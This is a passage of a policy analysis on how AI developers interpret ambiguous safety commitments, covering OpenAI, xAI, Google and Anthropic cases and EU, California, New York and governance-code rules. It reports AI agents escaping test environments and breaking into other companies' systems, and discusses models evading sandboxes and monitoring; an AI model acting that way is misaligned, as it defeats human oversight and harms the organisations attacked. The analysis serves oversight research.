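OpenAI had already said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cybersecurity model needed safeguards for internal deployment. It said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

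### Two readings of one table row

The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in the framework, but in a neighboring column that describes risks. OpenAI warned there that a model with long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes or monitoring and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are due | High cybersecurity capability and large-scale internal deployment | Both of those, plus long-range autonomy |
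| Support in the same row | The safeguard entry doesn't mention autonomy | The risk entry does, and the safeguards are "risk-specific" |
| Support elsewhere in the framework | A developer can cite lack of autonomy as an argument within its safeguards report | A misalignment report is listed as the response to long-range autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards due | No safeguards due, because OpenAI judged that the model lacked the autonomy |

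The critics' reading fits the text better. The safeguard entries state their own conditions, such as external deployment for protections against misuse, so a drafter who wanted to add a condition about autonomy had an obvious place to put it. The framework lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously, but that argument belongs in a report that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy needs no such report.

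The best support for OpenAI's reading is the separate entry on long-range autonomy. If High cybersecurity capability always required misalignment safeguards, that entry would add nothing for cybersecurity. But it would still add something for biology, where the High safeguards cover only misuse and security, so the critics' reading is also consistent with both passages.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards as "probably" among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability. The summary is useful evidence because its author had no stake in the later release and evidently read the wording as the critics did, though without complete confidence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode saw no ambiguity, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler didn't either.

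The readings differ less than they appear to, since both make the model's autonomy relevant. They disagree over whether OpenAI had to present its argument about autonomy in a formal report. For such a report, OpenAI would have needed either that argument or better safeguards, because it acknowledges in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate. The monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, so it couldn't prevent harm.

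### A condition without a reliable test

Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and used tests of other skills, such as TerminalBench, as a rough guide. The spokesperson said that these tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

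The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. But *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and lost track of its reasoning between stages. The framework's definition requires enough autonomy to carry out something like a severe cyberattack on its own. A model can improve greatly without meeting that definition, so OpenAI may well have been right about the facts.

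OpenAI used different standards of proof for hacking and long-range autonomy. It assumed High hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did not yet have evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed to rule that ability out, and it had no robust test for doing so. The safeguards could then have applied even on OpenAI's own reading of the table.

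This case is a disputed trigger, though it is close to a changed rule. OpenAI stated its intended meaning in the document released with the model, and outsiders can't tell whether it was clarifying the rule or amending it. Drafts or internal messages from April 2025 might settle this, but only an investigator could demand them. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

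### What followed

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan covered the dispute again in late July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) and reported no enforcement action.

OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Six months later, OpenAI still wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework OpenAI was applying.

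OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the text of its framework. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that could block internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also lists alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment. These are broadly the kind of safeguards the critics had wanted in February. OpenAI can adopt them without conceding that the framework already required them.

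### Whether a model was "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems. Critics asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

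Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. He acknowledged that this could be disputed, because the flaws they exploited might not have covered "all severity levels". That doubt affects only the first route to meeting the definition. The second has no severity requirement, but it does not specify what makes a target hardened or an attack strategy new.

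OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. Its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had assessed earlier models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra, which had not been involved in July, the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not given that label to the other model involved, which was unreleased. Neither statement explains why the July attack did not meet the definition of Critical.

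This trigger is also disputed, and the company that must stop work if a model is Critical also decides whether it is. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident, which was more cautious than its classification required. With Astra, it paused the work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. Critics could say that a partial pause isn't a halt. OpenAI could answer that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards, although another passage also requires those safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

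OpenAI had also written in the framework that it would "expect to further update" the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before any such update. Even if it did, OpenAI broke no promise, because "expect" expresses a forecast.

The July incident also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition seemed to have been met. In August, OpenAI said that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its largest training runs and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test, and it isn't obvious that a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could still dispute whether the provision applied even if everyone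 agreed that the models had long-range autonomy.

### xAI's limit and Google's earlier tests

Disputes about scope can arise even when a pledge sets a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published its 50% limit on the dishonesty test MASK, which Gallagher reads as barring xAI from deploying any model that exceeds it. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

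This explanation has some merit, since a coding tool may seldom need to answer the kind of question used in MASK. Gallagher replies that the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, a risk that is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding tools often do. She mentions no exception for coding models in the framework. If xAI already had such an exception in mind, it could have added a sentence saying so a week earlier, and the apparent breach would have been a named exception. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher puts at 49%, just inside the limit.

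Google's case is harder to classify. In its framework, Google commits to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations had cleared the model for release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though in her account Google did not confirm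 it.

In its first answer, Google disputes that the update triggered the pledge, because it treats the update as covered by the old evaluations. Its second answer suggests that it may have done what it promised without publishing the results. Gallagher's figures don't settle the dispute, and they may overstate what the update added, because they compare the new Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than with the previous Deep Think. Still, a 53-point increase is hard to call immaterial. A better score on abstract puzzles doesn't by itself show that a model has become more dangerous, but "a material increase in performance" is not limited to dangerous abilities.

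### What Anthropic admitted and what it replaced

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, said it had not always met the "full letter" of the requirements, and named the shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests with others, and the policy was unclear about how to record such changes. Some evaluations had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. An Anthropic researcher later described this last problem as significant, but thought the models were far enough below the thresholds that better testing probably would not have changed the result.

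Anthropic's three-day delay is the clearest admitted breach among these cases. The company could measure the delay because its policy set an interval between evaluations. If the policy had said "regularly, as appropriate", there would have been no deadline to miss. Anthropic admitted the delay in the same announcement that introduced a revised policy with a longer interval.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also contained a less noticed promise to publish a fuller list of security measures for ASL-3, its next safety level, after the research organization RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but an outside reader who compared the original and revised policies that October reported that the list had never appeared. The revised policy replaced many of the earlier specific measures with a description of the attackers Anthropic's security had to withstand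 and how the company would check its defenses.

Anthropic could argue that it had promised a list only of measures it had "implemented", and that it did not activate ASL-3 protections until May 2025. The promise also set no date other than the release of RAND's report, so nobody could say when it became overdue. The case fits best under changed rules, although a reported lapse came first. The reader who noticed it at first criticized the new security standard as too vague, but later decided that committing to particular measures would waste effort while nobody knew which ones would work best. He still thought that strong versions of the looser approach needed outside audits.

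The promise to define ASL-4 is a clearer example of a changed rule. Anthropic originally promised to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy, updated that month, did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the published history of changes. Anthropic later said that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds.

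Anthropic had changed the text before the release, so it did not break the policy then in force. It had also disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, where few readers would have looked. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes need board approval. That requirement makes a hasty change less likely, but it doesn't give outsiders a say or advance notice.

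### Which disputes come to light

| Case | Kind | Wording that could have prevented the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed trigger | Autonomy stated as a condition, with a test for it |
| OpenAI, July 2026 models | Disputed trigger | Definitions of "hardened" and "all severity levels" |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Disputed scope | A list of the models that the limit covers |
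| Google, Deep Think | Disputed trigger | A named measure of performance and the size of gain that counts |
| Anthropic, late evaluations | Admitted breach | None needed, because the policy set an interval |
| Anthropic, security list | Changed rule after a reported lapse | A publication date |
| Anthropic, ASL-4 definition | Changed rule | A notice period before changes take effect |

Seven cases can't show how often companies break their promises. Anthropic's first framework alone contained dozens of commitments, and nobody has checked every commitment in every framework. The Midas Project, which looks for failures, gathered or helped to publicize four of the seven cases. xAI's and Google's explanations come from the Midas Project's summary.

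In October 2024 a critic accused Anthropic of passing off an actual safety threshold as just a warning line. He withdrew the accusation after other readers pointed out that the policy had listed its test tasks only as placeholders.

But how the cases were selected matters much less for the claim that such disputes happen at all. One well-documented case is enough to show that a company can release a model without an outside body first ruling on what an unclear provision means, then answer an accusation with its own reading of it. OpenAI's February dispute is such a case, because both the framework and the company's explanation are public. It doesn't show that OpenAI left the wording unclear on purpose. OpenAI pointed out the ambiguity in its own system card, which it would have had little reason to do if it had planned to exploit it.

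The cases are also skewed toward companies that made definite commitments. Critics could accuse xAI because it had published a number, and Anthropic could be three days late because it had a schedule. None of the seven disputes depended on the phrases "as appropriate" or "where applicable", as one would expect if conduct can't contradict them. A company that had published only a promise to act responsibly where applicable would not appear in the table, however it behaved.

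## AI rules that make companies say what they follow

Critics have accused OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic of departing from their own frameworks. In each case, the company could act on its own interpretation of its framework before any outside body ruled on it. Officials in the EU and California can now challenge such interpretations and seek fines. The EU also asks companies which parts of its code they accept, while California requires them to follow the frameworks they write.

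### Signing the EU code by chapter

The EU's code of practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The safety and security chapter is for the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

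A provider may leave out a chapter when it signs. Under the European Commission's rules for signatories, it then loses the benefits of that chapter and must show another way that it meets the corresponding duties in the Act. The main benefit is that officials focus on whether a signatory follows the code, so it doesn't have to defend its own method. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Commission may count a signature in a company's favor when setting a fine.

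With three chapters, companies have only eight combinations to choose from, and the Commission publishes the signatures of those that agree to appear on its list. A provider with no systemic-risk models may still sign the safety chapter, but the Commission expects it to say which of its models the chapter will cover.

Signing the GPAI Code of Practice is a limited commitment. Providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere" and can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission deems signatories compliant, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. A company could therefore follow every measure in the code and still break the law.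 It could also skip a measure and satisfy the law in another way.

### What xAI and Meta have to show

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of only the safety chapter, and did not list Meta.

xAI explained its choice in a statement quoted by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. It supported the safety chapter, but called requirements elsewhere in the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes what it turned down. Under the transparency chapter, signatories document each model on a standard form, keep the record for ten years and normally answer requests from companies that build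 on the model within 14 days. Under the copyright chapter, their web crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website says what it does not want copied, and copyright holders get a contact point for complaints.

xAI may do some of this already. Its crawlers might respect every robots.txt file on the web, and its signature would look the same. A chapter is a large unit, so a company that objects to one measure and a company that objects to all of them make the same entry on the list. xAI's adherence is specified by chapter and unspecified below that level. The Act still requires it to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

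Meta has to show, without relying on the code, that it complies with every duty that applies to it. The Commission expects providers that don't rely on the code to report their measures to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, and to explain why those measures are enough. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's practices with each measure in the code. Officials know less about how these providers work, so the providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

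Readers would learn more from a good gap analysis than from a signature. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Commission says it doesn't. If Meta marked each measure that it thinks the Act doesn't require, the two sides would at least know which measures they disagree about. But a gap analysis is only one example of how a company might explain itself. The rules also direct the explanation to the AI Office and don't require the company to publish it, so the public might know only that Meta declined to sign, even if officials had a precise account of its exceptions.

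### What stays open inside a signed chapter

A company that signs the safety chapter accepts all of it, but many of the measures depend on the word "appropriate". The table takes its text from the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | What the company decides | What limits its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Where each tier begins | Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached |
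| Safety margin | How wide it is | It must allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later gains in ability |
| Safety measures | Which ones are "appropriate" | They must be sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them |
| Listed security measures | Whether to replace some of them | The replacement must achieve the same objective, and the company must justify it to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Which qualified evaluators to use | The company may go without them only in two stated situations |

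The entry on safety measures is the loosest. The chapter gives eight examples, from filtering training data to restricting who can use a model, but requires none of them. A signatory also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it must give the AI Office a detailed justification and say when that justification would no longer hold.

The last two entries are much stricter. A company that doesn't restrict the use of removable media, such as USB sticks, must find another way to stop malware from spreading through them and explain to the AI Office why it works. A company that skips outside evaluation must show either that its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment, or that it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example. The Seoul commitments let a company explain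 "how, if at all" it involves outsiders, whereas the chapter accepts only these two reasons for skipping outside evaluation.

A company is exempt from applying the chapter's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. For example, if a company guards a model that scores 70 on some overall measure and the best downloadable model scores 65, its duty ends when another developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 72. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. But the text doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming.

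"Appropriate" is also more specific here than in a voluntary pledge. In the chapter's preamble, signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. They also agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to read it together with any guidance from the AI Office. A company can still argue that a weak safeguard was appropriate, but an official with access to its unredacted reports can disagree. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

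At least once a year after releasing a model, signatories must also assess whether they have followed their frameworks, including any non-adherence and the reasons for it. Anthropic voluntarily admitted to non-adherence in 2024. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, the AI Office receives the framework and its updates within five business days, but the measure on notifications doesn't mention these assessments. The public may see even less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when needed to reduce risk.

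### A year of good faith

The European Commission promised on a question-and-answer page that, for the first year, signatories who did not implement the whole code immediately would not count as having broken their commitments. The AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply fully. Some leniency was hard to avoid, because the Commission published the code only three weeks before the Act's duties began, and strong security takes time to build.

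Neither that page nor the Commission's rules for signatories called for a public list of unfinished measures. From August 2025 to August 2026, a company could therefore sign and adhere only partially, and only the company, and perhaps the AI Office, could say which measures it was following. With a dated public list of unfinished measures, companies would have had the same time to finish, and everyone else would have known what to expect.

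The Commission described its tolerance of incomplete implementation in two ways. The question-and-answer page limited it to the first year, with full enforcement, including fines, from 2 August 2026. The rules for signatories gave no end date and said only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" regard incomplete implementation as a breach. The question-and-answer page is the better guide, since Bristows found the same cutoff in the Commission's guidelines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

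The change in August was less abrupt than the deadline suggests. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that talks with providers remain the "first tool of choice". If talks fail, the AI Office can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn or fine its provider. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A signatory that is late with a measure can no longer cite the promise of good faith, but the AI Office will probably talk to it before imposing a fine.

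The office also has few people for the work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a staff of 145, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it does, the meaning of "appropriate" could become fairly clear for those companies but stay vague for the rest.

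### Requests for information, but no formal case

The Commission began by sending companies letters requesting information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported in August that more than 30 companies had received requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes a press report, the Commission sent two sets of letters. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, and selected developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. Some developers got no letter in the second set because they had already been in close talks with the Commission.

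The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, and no formal case was open when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this on 6 December.

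The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In an emergency, it may also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach. To fine a company, the Commission must open formal proceedings, in which the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

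The dispute over these incidents is again about scope. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests of unreleased models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The safety chapter that both companies signed is clearer than the Act on this point. It calls for signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and lists sandboxes among the measures to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems. But the Commission says that the code doesn't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, OpenAI and Anthropic could have fallen short of the code without breaking any law.

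### California's duty to follow your own framework

California's law, SB 53, applies without companies having to sign anything. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a safety framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

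The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, any of which a developer could leave out of a voluntary document. The subjects include the thresholds a developer uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject on the list, the first of which is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Cedar, the invented company that follows its pledge "where applicable", could write: "We review relevant standards regularly and incorporate them as appropriate." That sentence arguably describes an approach, but it doesn't name any standard that Cedar follows or has rejected. The statement about standards that SB 53 requires can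 therefore itself be unspecified partial adherence.

The law also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. It excuses a statement that was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such excuse for failing to comply. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company that had honestly misread its own rule might escape liability for saying that it complied but still be liable for breaking the rule.

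Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. The maximum under the European AI Act is much higher. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could owe $300 million.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

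New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. If the office reads every framework, it could ask a company what its qualifiers mean before anything goes wrong, which a prosecutor is less likely to do.

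President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so displacing either law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. If both were displaced and not replaced, American developers' frameworks would be voluntary again at home, though the EU's rules would still apply to models they sell in Europe.

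### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 code of conduct has no regulator, but the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting system for it since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the replies. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies.

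The questionnaire has seven sections, on subjects such as identifying risks, information security, marking AI-made content and investing in safety research. Answers on a shared form are easier to compare than the Brennan Center's letters, because every respondent faces the same questions and a short answer stands out beside a long one. But most of the questions ask how an organization does something, and the form doesn't ask respondents to mark each of the code's eleven actions as followed or not followed. A company may volunteer that it has no watermark, but it can also fill in all seven sections with things it does well and leave readers to work out what is missing. The OECD doesn't verify the answers.

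An extra column would fix much of this. Respondents could mark each of the eleven actions as followed, partly followed or not followed, and add a sentence explaining any they don't fully follow. This would take little effort, since a company that can describe its practices in seven sections presumably knows which actions it has left out.

### Whether a duty to adhere rewards vague promises

A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer writes 20 firm commitments into its Californian framework and has a 10% chance of breaking each one in a given year. If every breach led to the maximum fine of $1 million, it would pay an average of $2 million a year. If it reworded all 20 with "we may consider", it could expect to pay almost nothing without changing its conduct.

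The fine is probably not the largest part of the incentive. A $2 million fine is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, and it is trivial for the leading developers. A lawsuit that exposed internal messages could do much more harm. Companies also have reasons to be specific, because customers and insurers may want to know what a developer does before they rely on it.

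The Midas Project's complaint that Anthropic's binding compliance document is vaguer than its voluntary policy is some evidence for the objection, though nobody knows what Anthropic would have written without the law. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this is weaker evidence than the timing suggests, because the promise was in the voluntary policy. A better test would compare how several companies worded their frameworks before and after the frameworks became enforceable.

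Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, is associated with the reply that fixed standards would be premature. If legislators can't yet say which tests and safeguards work, they may do better to let companies write their own rules and learn from the results. Europe has already had trouble with one fixed threshold. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that its duties would fall on 5 to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models.

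Like other defenses of open wording, Ball's point supports letting companies choose their tests more than it supports letting them keep quiet about which ones they chose. Under the EU chapter, a signatory sets its own risk tiers, so officials don't have to know in advance where danger begins. But the tiers must be measurable, so a vague word like "severe" isn't enough. California could do something similar with the first item on its list by having each developer name the standards it has adopted and those it has considered and rejected. The developer could revise its own list whenever the science changed.

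## Comply or explain in corporate governance

A developer can satisfy California's law with a statement about industry standards that doesn't name any standard it follows. Companies listed on European stock exchanges must be more specific when they report on how their boards work. Under a rule called "comply or explain", they must either follow each provision of a published code of good governance or name the ones they depart from and give reasons.

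Comply or explain began in Britain in 1992, when a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury, a former head of Cadbury Schweppes, published a short code for company boards. The code wasn't law, but the London Stock Exchange required listed companies to state whether they complied with it and to give reasons if they didn't. *The Emergence of ‘Comply or Explain’ as a Global Model* describes an approach that put flexibility and market discipline first. Investors would decide whether a company's reasons were good enough.

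The EU adopted the rule in 2006, and it is now in Article 20 of Directive 2013/34/EU. A listed company must publish a governance statement that identifies its code, the parts it departs from and its reasons. *European Corporate Codes and Their Effectiveness* (Wymeersch, 2013) quotes the earlier version, which also required a company that applied none of a code's provisions to explain why. Under that version, Dogwood, the invented company that refused to sign the five-provision pledge, would have had to explain its refusal.

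The duty also covers a code that a company has adopted by choice, so the company can't follow it "in part" without listing the parts. Article 20 applies only to corporate governance codes, not to a company's statement that it supports an AI pledge.

### One AI provision explained in five parts

A company could meet the duty to give reasons with one uninformative sentence. In its 2014 recommendation *on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014/208/EU), the European Commission therefore asks companies to report five things about each departure. The recommendation isn't binding, unlike Article 20.

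Birch accepted all of the invented pledge except provision 4, which requires signatories to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. Suppose Birch sells its model to hospitals and explains its exception as the Commission asks.

| What the Commission asks for | Birch's answer |
|---|---|
| How the company departs from the provision | It reports serious incidents within 15 days |
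| Why | Hospitals hold the records of what happened and take about ten days to release them |
| How it reached the decision | The board approved the exception in March, on the advice of its safety committee |
| When it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary | 1 January, when new contracts will give it direct access to the records |
| What it does instead, and how that serves the provision's purpose | It switches off the affected feature at every hospital within 24 hours, so that the same fault can't harm other patients |

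When Birch had only named its exception, it could handle incidents however it liked. Now that it has given two time limits and a date for full compliance, a report on day 20 would contradict its explanation. Critics can also challenge the explanation. They could ask why Birch doesn't tell the government about an incident at once and send the records later, since provision 4 doesn't mention records.

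The third answer matters if a company's policy staff sign pledges that its engineers have never read. If the board discussed an exception, at least somebody senior knows about it.

The Commission itself qualifies the fifth item with "where applicable". The phrase does little harm there, because a company either has or hasn't adopted an alternative to the provision, and readers will notice if it doesn't describe one.

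The Commission also advises those who write codes to separate the parts that no company may depart from, the parts subject to comply or explain, and the parts that are purely voluntary. Among the joint AI pledges, the EU's AI Pact comes closest to this, with three core commitments and a list of optional ones.

### Naming the provision

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the UK code, is strict about how companies word their claims. Under its March 2026 guidance, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*, companies can either state that they complied with every element of the provisions or cite the provisions they departed from and say where in the annual report the explanation is.

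The FRC then quotes statements that fail this test. In one, a company says it complied with "all relevant provisions of the Code" other than where "expressly stated below". The FRC says the statement would be clear if a list followed, but in many cases the reader has to search the annual report for the sentence that discloses the departure. The wording may come from the UK's Listing Rules, under which companies state whether they complied with "all relevant provisions". The rules also require a company that didn't comply to set out which provisions it missed, for how long and why.

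The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), an earlier edition of the guidance, gives a model sentence in which a company says it complied with everything "except for provision 9". Under that provision, the chair should be independent when appointed and should not also be the chief executive.

Partial adherence can count as full compliance with the UK code if the company specifies which parts it followed. Two provisions of the code refer to a separate standard for audit committees, the board members who oversee the company's accounts and auditors. A committee may carry out only the points of the standard that are relevant to its company. "Relevant" leaves open which points apply, much as Cedar's "where applicable" does, but the FRC accepts partial adherence as compliance if the annual report makes clear which points the committee followed and which it didn't.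 A committee that follows none of the standard must declare a departure from both provisions.

The FRC found that several companies reported full compliance although they had clearly departed from at least one provision, and it warns that readers may then doubt the rest of the annual report. In the sample behind the 2021 guidance, one company hadn't acknowledged a departure that outsiders could detect. Its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, and the limit is nine.

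### The spirit of the code

The UK Corporate Governance Code requires companies to apply its broad principles. They must also either follow its more specific provisions or explain an alternative "within the spirit of the Code". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, regards a good explanation as evidence of better governance than box-ticking, especially if the provision doesn't suit the company. The FRC therefore uses "spirit" with approval, whereas a company that says it follows an AI pledge "in spirit" is being very vague.

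A British company appeals to the spirit of the code after naming the provision it isn't following, so readers can assess whether its alternative serves that provision's purpose. They can't do this when a company says only that it supports the spirit of a pledge, because they don't know what it has replaced or with what. Palantir's letter to the Brennan Center went some way toward the British model, since it invoked the spirit of the White House commitments and then went through them one by one.

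The FRC's five criteria for an explanation are the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what the company does about them, a timescale, and understandable, persuasive language. The Commission doesn't ask about risks, but it does ask how the company reached its decision, which the FRC does not. To satisfy the FRC, Birch would need to add a row on risk to its table. The row would say that if another developer's model had the same fault, the government might learn of it 12 days later than the pledge intended, and it would describe what Birch was doing about that.

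The FRC has relaxed these criteria. In 2021 it expected companies to address all five, but the 2026 edition calls them "a helpful checklist" and lets companies decide how far to address each one.

### How often companies depart from the code

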